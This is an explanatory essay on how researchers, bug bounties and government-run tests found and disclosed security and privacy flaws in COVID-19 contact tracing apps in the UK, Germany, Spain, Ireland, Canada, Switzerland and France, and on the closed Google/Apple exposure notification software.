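9to5Mac's *Source code analysis reveals seven security holes in UK contact tracing app* quotes the two researchers as writing that this "completely undermines core security goals of the protocol". But Culnane told the BBC that the risk was fairly low, because an attacker would first have to break into a well-protected server. Both statements can be true, since the first is about the damage an attack could do and the second is about how likely it is.

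Another problem was that the broadcast code lasted 24 hours, compared with about 15 minutes in GAEN. ITPro's *UK contact-tracing app has multiple serious security flaws* quotes an example of what this could reveal. Someone who saw an uploaded log could compare the codes recorded between 3 and 5 a.m. with those recorded between 11 p.m. and midnight to learn whether the uploader had woken up and gone to bed beside the same partner.

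Levy had stated the 24-hour period openly and explained that it would let the phone count the different codes it had received and tell the user how many people they had been close to that day. The app security company Approov looked for this feature in the beta and reported that it did not appear to exist.

A receiver could also track a phone for longer than a day, although Levy had written that nobody could link one day's code to the next. The codes themselves could not be linked, because the phone made each one from a fresh random key. But phones that stayed near each other also exchanged "KeepAlive" messages, which the app timed with a counter that advanced predictably. If a receiver picked up the counter at 4,117 just before a phone changed its code, and at 4,118 with an unfamiliar code just afterwards, it could link both codes to one phone, and could repeat this every day. Levy's list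 of the data that phones exchanged did not include this counter.

The program differed from the paper more plainly in how it handled contact logs. Levy had written that the app would encrypt a user's log with the shared secret key before uploading it. The beta did not, and it also stored the log unencrypted on the phone. Culnane considered the unencrypted storage a higher risk than the registration flaw, because anyone who got hold of the phone might learn something from the log. The police, for example, could have used the logs on two people's phones to work out when the two had met.

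The missing encryption also made another of the seven problems worse. The app measured signal strength every eight seconds during each encounter, so two phones that met would record closely matching series of readings. If both users later uploaded their logs, someone able to read the uploads could pair the two records and match the broadcast codes to installation numbers without the server's private key, which was supposed to be the only way to do this.

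iMore's *Laughable security flaws identified in NHS contact tracing app* reports that the researchers thought the British app had better protections than Singapore's or Australia's and expected the planned changes to deal with many of their concerns.

### The NCSC's reply

Levy responded on 18 May in the NCSC's *NHS Covid-19 app security* (2020). Levy admitted "some weaknesses" in registration and, according to Bloomberg's *U.K. Concedes Trial Track-and-Trace App Has Security Flaws* (2020), attributed them to a "conscious decision" to get a trial version running quickly. The developers would introduce a more secure scheme after the trial. In the meantime, the app accepted only certain server certificates, which the IT company Lineal describes as a way of reducing the risk. This check makes it harder to impersonate the server but does not help if an attacker has taken over the real one.

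Levy conceded that the team had overlooked the possibility of linking the broadcast codes. Computer Weekly's *NCSC discloses multiple vulnerabilities in contact-tracing app* adds that Levy thought the original documents might have made the NCSC look as if it did not take such tracking seriously. The developers would randomise the KeepAlive counter but keep the 24-hour code, which the NCSC defended as necessary for an accurate record of social contacts.

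Levy wrote that encrypting the logs "just couldn't be done in time for the beta". Until the developers added encryption, anyone who compromised Cloudflare, which handled traffic between the phones and the server, could read the uploads. Encryption would also protect the logs on the phone and hide the eight-second readings.

Levy also corrected the design paper, which had treated the infrastructure provider and the health service as the same entity. That assumption probably explains why keys and logs were not better protected from Cloudflare, which the paper in effect counted as part of the NHS. Other corrections concerned the server's architecture, the handling of users' internet addresses and how the app prepared uploads.

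The reply also dealt with NHSX's policy on reporting flaws, which forbade people to publish any details of a flaw they had reported "without consent from NHSX". NHSX could therefore have kept a flaw secret indefinitely by not answering. The rule contradicted the NCSC's own policy, and Levy withdrew it. "Responsible security researchers shouldn't be arbitrarily gagged if the developer doesn't respond", Levy wrote, explaining that the line had slipped through the final review. The rule had stood for less than two weeks after the code came out, and Culnane and Teague published their report in the same week as the reply. Levy also promised regular summaries of unresolved problems, so that researchers could see which ones the team already knew about.

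An NCSC spokesman told the BBC that the agency had been aware of most of the problems. That claim is consistent with the registration scheme and the missing encryption, which were deliberate shortcuts, but not with the linking of codes. It also means officials knew of weaknesses that the public did not know about. Levy's paper had warned that the first release might lack some features, but readers would still have believed that uploads were encrypted.

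Levy did not respond to the two researchers' main criticism, that a central server would collect records of who had met whom. Culnane was confident that the NCSC would fix the technical faults, but wanted a law limiting the use of the data and setting a date for its deletion, as Australia had. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, said that existing data protection law was enough. Four months later, Teague (2020), in *Privacy-preserving contact tracing probably isn't*, credited the NCSC with writing up the problems "nicely" and promising to fix them. By then the UK had abandoned the centralised design, so the public nationwide never used an app with the promised repairs.

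### The German server

The German government commissioned the software company SAP and Deutsche Telekom to build the Corona-Warn-App, a decentralised app based on GAEN. They developed both the app and its server as open source. Alvaro Muñoz, a researcher at GitHub's security lab, found a flaw in the server that could have let an attacker run commands on it without logging in.

Muñoz came across the Corona-Warn-App server during a broader search of public code. GitHub's *Securing the fight against COVID-19 through open source* explains that the lab had been investigating a common mistake in Java programs and had written a query to find it with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for patterns. The server appeared in the results when the lab ran the query on large numbers of public projects.

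The mistake was in how the server handled error messages. An infected user's phone uploaded its daily keys along with other details, including the countries the user had visited. The server checked each country against a list of supported ones. If it did not recognise an entry, it created an error message that repeated the text the phone had sent. It then passed the message to a component that treated text as a template and executed anything written between curly brackets after a dollar sign. An attacker could therefore send a command in place of a country's name, and the server would run it.

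Uploads required a one-time code that proved the diagnosis, but the server checked the countries before the code. An attacker did not need a valid code, or even the app. Checking the code first would have helped only a little, because anyone with a positive test could still have carried out the attack.

To confirm the flaw, Muñoz's team installed the server software on its own machine and wrote a small attack that made the software reveal its settings, including the database password. The team did not touch the real server, which might have had extra protection, so nobody outside the project knows whether the attack would have worked there.

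Unlike the server in Qatar, which gave out names and locations, the German server held no names or contact records, and it was going to publish the uploaded keys anyway. GitHub was more concerned about the integrity of Germany's pandemic response. An attacker with the database password might, for instance, have been able to add false keys, or delete real ones so that people received no warning.

According to G5 Cyber Security's *German COVID-19 Contact-Tracing Vulnerability Allowed RCE*, the app came out in June 2020 after only 50 days of development. Muñoz reported the flaw on 21 October, about four months later. The flaw was newer than the app. Belgium had copied the server code for its own app, and GitHub found the Belgian version safe because the copy predated the mistake. GitHub does not date the mistake more precisely, so the flaw existed for at most about four months before Muñoz reported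 it.

The handling was quick and orderly. The project's Corona-Warn-App reporting rules asked researchers to use a private form at SAP and not GitHub's public discussion pages. GitHub Security Lab gives this timeline for 2020:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 21 October | The lab reports the flaw to SAP |
| 22 October | SAP acknowledges the report |
| 23 October | A fix appears in the public code |
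| 27 October | The operators install the fixed version on the server |
| 28 October | SAP asks the lab to stay silent while the BSI, Germany's federal cyber security agency, tests the fix |
| 1 November | The developers add a more thorough fix |
| 9 November | SAP tells the lab that the BSI has confirmed the fix |

The first fix removed the user's text from the error messages. The second stopped templates from executing commands, so that the same mistake elsewhere in the program would do no harm. The technology press had reported the story by 19 November, when CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2020), a daily digest from Austria's computer emergency team, included it.

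The timeline also shows a weakness of developing in public. The fix was in the open code for four days while the server still ran the old version, so anyone who followed the project's changes closely could have worked out the flaw from it. The fix had been public for five days by the time SAP asked for silence.

### Spain's revealing uploads

Spain's Radar COVID, also a GAEN app, had a flaw in its traffic pattern. NVD's *CVE-2020-26230*, published on 13 November 2020, explains that only people who had tested positive uploaded keys to the server, so connecting to upload them revealed the diagnosis even if the traffic was encrypted.

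Many parties could see the upload, including the mobile network, the home internet provider, an employer's network manager and a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi. To identify the person diagnosed, they had to link the upload to other information they had. An internet provider could look up the customer's contract. Others might find an identifier in another app's unencrypted traffic from the same phone.

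The developers fixed this by having every user's phone send dummy uploads, as Troncoso and colleagues had recommended months earlier, so an upload no longer proved that the user had tested positive. Dummy uploads also have to be the same size as real ones, because encryption does not hide the length of a message.

Their timing matters too. The first corrected versions, 1.0.7 on Android and 1.0.8 on iPhones, used a uniform distribution for the dummy traffic, and version 1.1.0 changed it to an exponential one. The NVD entry does not give the reason, but exponential waiting times have a useful property. If T is the waiting time until the next upload and λ is the average rate of uploads, then

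P(T > s + t | T > s) = P(T > t) = e<sup>−λt</sup>

Having already waited a time s does not change the chance of waiting a further time t. Knowing when the last upload happened does not help an observer predict the next one, so a real upload between two fake ones does not look out of place.

The risk that COVID-positive users could be identified was already well known. MITRE's official catalogue record, *Deanonymization of COVID-19 positive users of Radar COVID*, links to security guidance from the group behind DP-3T. Germany had followed such advice, and its server code, published on GitHub, uses the label "cwa-fake" to separate fake uploads from real ones. The Spanish developers had built on a sound protocol but left out one of its protections, the fake uploads.

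### Ireland and Canada

In October 2020 the firm Symbolic Software reviewed two more GAEN apps, COVID Green (the software behind Ireland's app) and Canada's COVID Alert, for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which arranges audits of open-source projects. Kobeissi and Lapiha (2020), in *COVID Green/COVID Tracker & COVID Alert/COVID Shield Contact Tracing Solutions*, found only minor faults in either app's code. They thought this was largely because the apps were simple and left most of the difficult work to Google's and Apple's software.

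The auditors considered two problems most pertinent, neither of them a coding error. One was that the Irish health service used Twilio, a company based outside Europe, to text one-time codes to patients who tested positive. Because only these patients received codes, Twilio could easily have compiled a list of the phone numbers of everyone who reported a diagnosis through the app. The auditors doubted that this respected the spirit of European data protection law, and suggested that medical staff read out the code over the phone instead.

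The developers replied that the Irish health authority and the data protection commissioner had approved using Twilio in advance, and that other countries using the software could choose a different provider. This addresses the legal doubt better than the practical one, since an approved company could still compile the list.

New users of the Canadian app saw a screen stating that the app had no way of knowing their location, name or address. Kobeissi and Lapiha objected that every request to the server reveals the phone's internet address. An internet address usually shows only a rough location, and linking it to a name requires the internet provider's help. "No way of knowing" was still too strong, and the auditors recommended rewriting the screen.

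One of the auditors' five other findings was that a user might be able to upload enough keys to overload everyone else's phone. Another was that COVID Green appeared to count contacts that took place after an infected person's key had become public. Once a key is public, anyone can broadcast codes made from it and set off false warnings. The developers answered both points by saying that the server already rejected such uploads. The auditors marked the first finding as resolved and the second as remedied, but they relied on the developers' word because their assignment excluded the server code.

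The remaining three findings were less serious. COVID Alert let the phone set the time of a report, which the developers called inconsequential because the server made little use of it. COVID Green displayed exact case numbers for each county, which might help neighbours identify a patient in a thinly populated county. COVID Alert's automated tests used empty keys instead of random ones, so they did not properly check the most sensitive part of the program.

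### How much the published code helped

None of these reviewers tried to find the same flaws without the source code, but the way each flaw worked suggests how someone might have done so.

| Flaw | Another way to find it | Time from publication of the code to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK, day-long broadcast code | Read the design paper | None; the paper came out first |
| UK, counter linking the days | Decompile the app, or record a phone's signals overnight | 5 days |
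| UK, unencrypted logs | Decompile the app | 5 days |
| UK, weak registration | Decompile the app and study its traffic | 5 days |
| Germany, commands in the country field | Try out attacks on the government's live server | 4 months at most |
| Spain, uploads only by infected users | Watch the network traffic | Unknown |
| Ireland, phone numbers passed to Twilio | Ask how the health service sends its texts | Unknown |
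| Canada, overstated privacy promise | Read the app's opening screens | Unknown |

Access to the source code mainly saved time for reviewers looking for flaws in the app. The COVIDSafe volunteers had already shown that withholding the source of a downloadable app does little to stop determined people from examining it. But a review without the source can easily be shallower. Approov reverse-engineered the released British app with ordinary tools and found that it sent the phone's model to the server as well as the postcode area. Approov also described the KeepAlive feature, but not the danger in its counter.

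Publishing the code made a much bigger difference in Germany. It let Muñoz attack a private copy of the server without risk to anyone. Otherwise, finding the flaw would have meant sending hostile input to a government computer and risking prosecution. The British and Australian governments published the code of their apps, which outsiders could have decompiled anyway, but withheld the server code, which outsiders had no other way to obtain.

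People who read source code can also misjudge what a system does. Dyke found Google Analytics and other trackers in the British code and warned that they might identify users. Eden had said that the public version used no third-party analytics and that some leftover tracking libraries might be present but switched off. Monitoring a running app's traffic would have been a better way to check whether the trackers were active than reading the code.

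Publishing source code also does not guarantee that anyone will notice a flaw. The German code was open to everyone from early on, and a company found the mistake by using a specialised tool to search many projects. GitHub later added the query to its standard set, so every Java project using its scanner now gets the same check. Attackers can run such searches too, so a flaw's visibility benefits the public only if someone well-intentioned finds it before an attacker does. None of the published accounts mentions an attack through the German flaw.

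The British reviewers could also read the code early. As Teague pointed out in September 2020, the UK published its app's source code and a description of its cryptography and held a trial on the Isle of Wight, while Australia released its app first and published the code and description later. Culnane and Teague's findings therefore reached the NCSC while the British app was still limited to the island.

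## Tests that governments organised

Anyone may read published code, but attacking a government's running server is usually a crime, and a researcher who finds a flaw needs somewhere to report it. Some governments dealt with both problems by inviting people to test their apps. Switzerland opened its test to anyone, France offered rewards through a commercial platform, and Germany hired professionals and gave them a copy of the system to attack.

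### Switzerland's public security test

SwissCovid was a GAEN app. Dehaye and Reardon (2020) recount in *SwissCovid* that a selected group of soldiers and civil servants tried the app before its public launch. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, which is separate from the British agency of the same name, opened a public security test on 28 May 2020, during that trial.

The Swiss National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) let people in any country test the SwissCovid system without registering or signing a non-disclosure agreement, but it did not pay them. Its rules, set out in a 2021 version of the NCSC's *Regarding the Public Security Test (PST) of the SwissCovid Proximity Tracing System*, let testers attack a separate test system in almost any way they liked, as long as they acted in good faith. Testers had to leave the live system alone and were not allowed to overload servers, trick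 staff, or use one hacked computer to reach others. The centre treated tests within these rules as authorised access under the criminal code. It also promised not to sue or report anyone who broke the rules by accident, a promise that the volunteers who decompiled Australia's COVIDSafe did not have.

The rules also restricted testers, who had to report through the centre's own form and could publish a finding only after the centre had published it.

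By 24 June the centre had received 81 reports, which NCSC's *Abschlussbericht Public Security Test des SwissCovid Proximity Tracing Systems* (2020), its final report, sorts as follows:

| Subject | Reports | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical questions, such as installation problems and error messages | 48 | 59% |
| Suggestions for improvement | 16 | 20% |
| Security | 11 | 14% |
| General questions | 6 | 7% |

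Most participants used the test to get technical support. Seven reported the same Android error message, and one sent a list of missing commas.

The final report describes none of the 11 security findings as critical and claims that each one led to a fix. The register of individual reports, NCSC's *SwissCovid Proximity Tracing System* (2021), does not support the second claim. Eleven of the entries received by that date clearly concern security, which matches the official total, but only three led to a change in the code. The developers stopped running a server program with more privileges than it needed, closed a file that the software had left open, and corrected how it generated random numbers. Two of these three reports came from DeepCode.ai, a company that sold automated code analysis. The developers also promised to turn off detailed logging before the launch. In four other cases they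 explained why no change was necessary or possible. The last three reports were about risks in the design, which the developers did not change.

The register's version of 16 March 2021 has 89 entries. Of these, 26 are duplicates, about eight describe faults that the developers or Google fixed, and eight describe risks that the centre called "acceptable". Most of the others are feature requests, questions, or faults that nobody could reproduce. The status column shows "done" for 88 of the 89 entries, whether the developers fixed the problem or accepted it.

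The nine entries that arrived after the final report are quite different from the early ones. Hardly any are requests for help, and six ended as accepted risks. The register records no code corrections resulting from any of them.

Dehaye and Reardon name two things that hindered the test. The app relied on Google's and Apple's closed software. Also, few people in Switzerland were infected at the time, so hardly any real keys reached the server and testers had little chance to watch the system do its main job.

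### How the centre answered INR-4434

The most ambitious report came from Serge Vaudenay, a cryptographer at EPFL, and Martin Vuagnoux, of the Geneva firm base23, who submitted it on 5 June 2020 (INR-4434 in the register). Vaudenay and Vuagnoux (2020) warned that third parties could identify infected users who reported through the app, and that attackers could send people false warnings. Users could also give themselves a false warning to get paid time off, and an infected person could sell the code that authorised an upload. They also objected that most of the system was closed software, a dispute that concerns Google and Apple more than the Swiss test.

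Because of the disclosure rule, they could not publish the report until 16 June. Parliament was debating the law on SwissCovid at the time and adopted it on 19 June. In *The Dark Side of SwissCovid* (2020), a web page about the affair, the two complain that critics attacked their report while they still could not show it to anyone. A short embargo is reasonable for a bug that developers can fix in a week, but it made much less sense for an argument about a design that the developers had no plans to change, especially just before a parliamentary vote.

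The NCSC replied point by point in *Security Issue Submission INR-4434*, and Vaudenay and Vuagnoux republished the reply on 17 June with their own remarks. The NCSC conceded that the source code needed better documentation. It answered that the risk was "known and documented" for replayed signals that cause false warnings, the tracking of phones by Bluetooth sensors, and the identification of users. The researchers wrote "Where?" beside two of these answers.

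The centre did name a document on replayed signals, but the document understated the risk. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux pointed out that it described the attack as possible only during the lifetime of one identifier, while they had reported a window about two hours longer. They were right, because GAEN accepts an identifier within two hours of the time it was due.

The centre's answer on whether attackers could identify infected users was also weak. The centre said that someone who captures a phone's signal does not yet know whose it is or whether that person has reported an infection. The researchers replied that an attacker could store signals with names and wait for a match to appear on the public list. In the assessment of replay attacks that the Swiss NCSC published on 15 June, the centre's own experts called this kind of unmasking feasible and acknowledged that the system had no defence against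 it.

On 17 June the two researchers could not find their report among the published results, and they asked how the centre chose what to publish. The later register includes a summary of their report.

Vaudenay and Vuagnoux had criticised the DP-3T design since April, and they thought its supporters had oversold decentralised apps. But they wrote that the problems were "certainly not" important enough for Switzerland to withdraw SwissCovid. They wanted the authorities to tell users about the risks openly. Calling the risks "known and documented" did not meet that request, because people who install the app may not know about risks that are well known to a few experts.

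### Keys from the future

A second case went much better for the person who reported it. Swiss health officials added ten fake keys to the public list every day to keep testing the software. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux (2020) explain in *Lessons from SwissCovid* that these keys had future dates.

A real key normally becomes public too late for anyone to misuse it. With a key for a coming day, an attacker could broadcast that day's identifiers in a crowded place, and phones nearby could later warn their owners of contact with an infected person. The attacker needed neither an infected accomplice nor an authorisation code. The keys were available in this form for three weeks after the launch.

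Paul-Olivier Dehaye reported the problem privately. On 17 July 2020 the technical team deleted all the future keys, finishing at 14:55, and turned off the daily fakes, which an internal script generated. NCSC's *Current reports* (2026) still includes the notice from that day, which explains the cause and thanks Dehaye for responsible disclosure. The notice does not give the date of his report, so the fix may have taken hours or days.

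The centre had received an earlier warning about the same service on 28 June, when an anonymous tester reported several problems with the fake keys that might let people distinguish them from real ones. The centre analysed the report, INR-5251, and accepted the risk. The tester described a different weakness, but a closer look at the fake keys then might have revealed their dates 19 days sooner.

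Another serious flaw followed within two weeks. To upload keys, a phone had to present a digitally signed token proving that a health official had authorised the upload. The token specified its own signature method, and the server accepted "none" as a valid method. Anyone could therefore write an unsigned token and upload keys without having tested positive. The operators corrected the live server on 27 July and published the patch on 30 July. This order was safer than Germany's, where the fix appeared in the public code four days before it reached the server.

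Vaudenay and Vuagnoux thought that attacks through these two bugs "could have been devastating" if attackers had found them first. Both bugs came to light within five weeks of the final report, which had mentioned no critical weaknesses. The software firm Zühlke also reviewed the app's code, and the server's in more depth, and found no significant vulnerabilities.

### What the public register added

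The register was supposed to list what people reported, but it omits those two bugs, which the centre announced separately. It also has no entry for at least one other report, number 4674, to which Dehaye sent an update in September 2020. This omission may explain why the final report counts 81 reports up to 24 June and the register only 80.

Even with these gaps, the register let outsiders compare the centre's claims with its actions and see its reasons for accepting risks. The centre most often argued that an assessment must consider whether an attacker would gain anything. This is sound in principle, since many possible attacks are not worth the trouble, but it depends on a guess about attackers' motives that new evidence can prove wrong.

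In November 2020, Dehaye offered new evidence from a website called coronadetective.eu, which had working code for attacking GAEN apps through a web browser. Dehaye argued that the risk was now less hypothetical, and cited a Dutch news report that seemed to connect the attack with a business. The centre answered that it was monitoring developments and considered the risk acceptable, but did not mention the business. A month earlier, Vaudenay, Vuagnoux and Vincenzo Iovino had triggered a false warning on a real phone and then cut the time the attack needed from at least ten minutes to less than 30 seconds. The centre accepted that risk too, noting that an attacker would usually have to be nearby.

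The centre's last entry, from February 2021, concerned a button on SwissCovid's warning screen that opened a government website and passed along the date of the risky contact. An employer that inspected its staff's web traffic could have seen who had received a warning, and for which day. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux proposed making the request look like any other visit to the site. The centre chose to inform users instead, and the developers decided to add an icon explaining that the app would send the date.

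People who disagreed with the centre's decisions had nobody to appeal to, but the register gave them a dated public record of their argument and the centre's answer, which journalists or members of parliament could use.

The centre relied on federal experts as well as the public. The experts tested every part of the system for several weeks, and an appendix to their assessment shows that they found at least one important gap before the launch. The Swiss NCSC reports that the experts suggested fake uploads to disguise the real ones and that the developers added them. Spain launched its app without this protection and had to add it later.

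### The 136 findings on the COVID certificate

In 2021 the centre ran two more public tests. One began on 9 June and covered SwissCovid 2.0, which added a check-in function for meetings and events. By 1 July nobody had reported anything relevant, according to NCSC's *Abschlussbericht Public Security Test des SwissCovid Proximity Tracing Systems 2.0* (2021).

The other test, which began on 31 May, covered Switzerland's COVID certificate, a digital proof of vaccination, recovery or a negative test. The certificate was not a contact tracing app, but the test shows how much of the work the public did alongside professionals. In July, NCSC (2021) announced 136 issues and vulnerabilities, a number it considered normal for such a complex project, and praised public participants for the time they had spent.

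That number comes from NCSC's register, *Swiss Covid Certificate* (2022), which attributes 112 of the 136 findings to the National Test Institute for Cybersecurity. The institute ran internal tests under the centre's supervision. At most 24 findings, or 18 per cent, came from the public. By February 2022 the developers had fixed 69 of the 136 and marked 45 as "wontfix". The rest were still open, impossible to fix, out of scope or false alarms.

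The centre defined "wontfix" as a problem it acknowledged but did not need to change, because the developers had followed explicit national or European requirements. That is plausible for some entries, such as those about which data the certificate contains, but hard to believe for one titled "SQL injection in immunity request backend". SQL injection lets an attacker enter database commands through an ordinary form, and no regulation requires software to allow that. The finding may have turned out to be harmless, but readers cannot tell, because the register gives only a title and a status for each of the institute's findings, while it describes most of the public's in detail. In February 2022, according to the register, a separate report with the details was still due to appear "soon".

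The register was also incomplete. Swissinfo reported in 2021 that the centre was holding back several critical flaws while it analysed them. Delaying publication of unfixed flaws is normal practice, but it means that the most serious flaws are the most likely to be missing from a public register.

### France's bug bounty

A consortium that included Inria, the national computer science institute, developed France's centralised app, StopCovid. On the advice of ANSSI, the national cyber security agency, the consortium set up a bug bounty on YesWeHack, a commercial platform that connects organisations with independent hackers. The agency's announcement (ANSSI, 2020) describes the bounty as adding to the agency's help with the design, an audit by its experts, and public review of the source code.

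The bounty opened on 27 May 2020, the day before the Swiss test. For the first week, only hackers chosen from the platform could take part. YesWeHack (2020) put their number at 20. The Daily Swig's *YesWeHack will pay up to $2,240 per flaw in app developers built* (2020) later put it at about 35, so the platform may have added more during the week. On 2 June, when the app came out, the scheme opened to everyone on the platform, which had more than 15,000 members.

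YesWeHack offered up to €2,000 for a critical flaw and up to €750 for a serious one. Anyone who found a minor or moderate flaw received a special-edition T-shirt. The company paid for the rewards itself because everyone on the project was working for free.

The first week produced seven findings, which the team listed on a public bug tracker. Two were functional faults and five were security flaws that the team considered minor to moderate, for which the published reward was a T-shirt.

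The agency had promised that contributors' findings would appear on YesWeHack's site and on the project's tracker. A year later, The Daily Swig (2021) reported that the scheme had confirmed 35 reports, but the agency declined to say what kinds of bugs they were. Readers can learn very little about an app's security from a confirmed total alone, because it doesn't distinguish minor bugs from critical ones.

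Organisers can publish detailed results from a bounty run on YesWeHack, as Swiss Post did after its private bounty for its electronic voting system. *Results from the private bug bounty programme* describes the most severe findings, which earned a total of €47,500, and reports that Swiss Post and the platform rejected 27 submissions. Such an account lets outsiders judge how strict the organiser was.

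A bounty is also poorly suited to objections about what an app is for. In April 2020, 471 French cryptography and security researchers signed a letter about StopCovid's privacy risks, and rewarding people for finding individual bugs could not settle their concerns. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux also report that StopCovid sent all of a user's contacts to the central server, including brief and distant ones that the server did not need. This fault did not help outside attackers, so a scale designed to rate attacks would probably have rated it too low. The developers apparently fixed it later.

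Any government invitation to test an app protects the people who accept it. Baptiste Robert, who found flaws in India's Aarogya Setu when it had no bug bounty, told The Daily Swig that this had been possible only because of a good relationship with the Indian government. Robert said that reporting a flaw there could be "super complicated" for "normal people".

### Germany's hired testers

The German government had professionals with inside access test the Corona-Warn-App throughout its life. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) organised the tests, and the security company ERNW took part. *CWA and CovPass* (Jeschke and Heinze, 2022), written by one person from each organisation, describes two years of this work on the Corona-Warn-App and CovPass, an app for COVID certificates.

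Every two weeks the testers spent five to seven days on the latest version of an app. They had white-box access, with the source code, unreleased versions of the apps and a dedicated copy of the servers. They also held workshops with the developers on what an attacker might try. For the Corona-Warn-App they usually covered 14 components: two mobile apps, three web interfaces and nine server systems. Outsiders who tested COVIDSafe could examine only the app.

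The testers began each round by comparing the new code with the previous version. They closely examined new features and any changes that looked important, and ran automated checks on the rest. This saved time, but Jeschke and Heinze admit that a list of changes provides little context and that it can be hard to tell which changes matter.

The method caught several flaws before they reached the public. One was an SQL injection vulnerability in the iPhone version of the Corona-Warn-App, which put text from the server directly into a database command. Another was in CovPassCheck, the app for checking other people's certificates. It validated the first certificate, but if the user tapped "scan another certificate", it read the next one without validating it, so a forged certificate could have been accepted.

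Repeated visits also let the testers check the repairs. The Corona-Warn-App let users send error logs to the developers, and a malicious file could run code in the browser of a developer who opened the page displaying the file's name. The first fix stopped the code but still let an attacker alter the page. The developers finally solved the problem by removing the file's name from the page. Amnesty could not check Qatar's repairs in this way.

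The assignment did not explicitly include software from other suppliers. The testers still came across several flaws in such software, including some that let an attacker run commands. The BSI reported the flaws to the suppliers.

Even with this access, the testers missed a server flaw that GitHub's security lab reported in October 2020. The flaw came from a change made after the launch, so one of the comparisons should have revealed it. The fortnightly tests were probably under way by then, because Jeschke and Heinze mention about 80 reports in two years. A test every two weeks would have produced 78, with 52 for the Corona-Warn-App and 26 for CovPass, which was a year younger. GitHub was searching for one kind of mistake, while the hired testers had to look for every kind in a few days.

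The BSI was not independent either, since by its own account it played a leading role in designing the app's security model as well as testing the result. A second invited team, from the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology and the Technical University of Darmstadt, also reported to the developers during the work. ATHENE's *Security check for the Corona App* reports no severe security gaps or signs of back doors.

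The public saw little of this work while it was going on. The SQL injection has an entry on the project's public GitHub page, but the reports went to the people running the project. Anyone who wants to read such a report may have to request it under freedom of information law, and may not get much. A request about Climedo, another system used in the pandemic, led to the release of BSI's *Pentest von CLIMEDO* (2021), a redacted letter to the health ministry that confirms a full test of the application and its servers.

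### Who tested, who saw the results and who judged them

| | Swiss public test | French bounty | German hired tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who could test | Anyone | Selected hackers for a week, then any member of the platform | Contracted professionals |
| What they could examine | Published code and a test system; not the live system | The app and its published code; the hosting company had a separate bounty | Source code, unreleased apps and a copy of the servers |
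| Who saw the results | Everyone, with some gaps | The project team; the public saw the first seven findings and later a total | The agency, the health authorities and the developers; the public saw a few examples |
| Who judged severity | The Swiss centre | The project team | The testers, reporting to the agency |
| Payment | None | Up to €2,000 per flaw | Professional fees |

The German testers had by far the best access to the system, and the Swiss certificate test suggests that professionals with such access also find the most flaws. Open invitations attracted many reports of little value, but they also brought in people like Dehaye, Vaudenay and Vuagnoux, who kept raising problems that the authorities would have preferred to consider closed. A government that can afford it has good reason to combine professional testing with an open invitation.

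None of the three countries let someone with no stake in the app make the final decision on how severe a flaw was. The public catalogue of flaws already offered a partial remedy for ordinary bugs. Outsiders, not the Australian government, had rated COVIDSafe's silent-pairing flaw there. But the catalogue rates faults in particular versions of a program, so it had no obvious place for most of the risk the Swiss centre accepted, which came from using Bluetooth in this way at all.

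## Tests of the closed Google and Apple software

Switzerland, Germany, Italy and Ireland published the source code of their apps, but the apps relied on GAEN to detect contacts, and Google and Apple kept GAEN closed. Researchers had to study it from outside, so they recorded its radio signals, intercepted phones' internet traffic, read Android's system log and altered phones' clocks.

### Whether SwissCovid was open source

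Serge Vaudenay and Martin Vuagnoux argued in their June 2020 report to the Swiss public security test that SwissCovid was not open source, because its core was closed and no independent auditor had examined it. Switzerland's NCSC replied that the term "always refers to the application itself and never to the underlying operating system", and gave the example of open-source programs for Windows.

The comparison with Windows is weak because an open-source word processor does the word processing in its own code, while SwissCovid left almost all the contact tracing to GAEN. *The Dark Side of SwissCovid* says the only real decision the app made was whether to show a warning. Testers who examined Italy's Immuni for the Dutch foundation NLnet in summer 2020 also called it "a thin wrapper around the GAEN framework". Vaudenay and Vuagnoux also denied that GAEN was part of the operating system. On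 Android it belonged to Google Play Services, a removable package, and an early version of SwissCovid ran on phones without it.

The centre argued more convincingly that Google and Apple already controlled the phone and could spy on users deeper in the system, so opening GAEN would hardly change the risk. This is true of deliberate spying but not of honest mistakes, which a trustworthy company can also make. The centre acknowledged that it had not thoroughly tested GAEN, though it had compared how SwissCovid behaved with and without it.

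Vaudenay and Vuagnoux exaggerated too. They wrote that GAEN had turned a decentralised system into a "non-transparent centralized one", although each phone still did its own matching and they had no evidence that the companies collected the results. They conceded that closing GAEN to other software blocked some attacks. But they were right about the main point, since SwissCovid's public code did not show how the app detected contacts. AI products built on another company's closed model raise a similar problem.

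Swiss law at first supported the two researchers. The act that parliament adopted on 19 June 2020 required the source code of every component to be public. Five days later, a government ordinance described GAEN as an aid to the app and exempted it from this requirement. On 21 July the companies released some code, but Apple's was only a sample, Google's was incomplete, and outsiders could run neither.

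### How GAEN measured distance and time

Douglas Leith and Stephen Farrell, computer scientists at Trinity College Dublin, tested how well GAEN measured contacts. Ireland's health service arranged the necessary access with Google. *Google/Apple Exposure Notification Due Diligence* describes how the pair placed two Google Pixel 2 phones a metre apart and checked every minute what GAEN had recorded.

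GAEN listened for other phones only about every four minutes, so its estimates of contact time rose in jumps. It reported two five-minute meetings, five minutes apart, as one contact of 20 minutes. It also appeared to use only one of the three radio channels on which Bluetooth phones broadcast. When two phones were half a metre apart, turning one could leave GAEN relying on a channel 10 decibels weaker than the strongest, which made the phones seem further apart than they were.

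Infrequent listening could also make GAEN miss contacts. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux (2022), in *SwissCovid in the Perspective of Its Goals*, calculate the effect for people who move around and are near each other only some of the time. SwissCovid needed about four successful scans to register 15 minutes. If two people spend a total of 15 minutes close together, the average number of scans in that time is λ = 15/4 = 3.75. Assuming that the number of scans N follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for randomly timed events,

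P(N ≥ 4) = 1 − e<sup>−λ</sup>(1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) ≈ 0.52

The app would therefore miss almost half of such contacts.

Google could also change the measurements without telling users. GAEN estimated distance from attenuation, the loss of signal strength between two phones:

attenuation = announced transmission power − corrected received power

In the Dublin tests, the Pixel 2 announced a power of −16 and the corrected received power was −86, which gave an attenuation of 70 decibels. Google later changed the announced power to −31 to allow for differences between phone models. With that change alone, the same two phones would have shown an attenuation of 55 decibels. Under the thresholds that Switzerland used from September 2020, an attenuation of 70 was too high to count, and 55 was on the border of counting in full.

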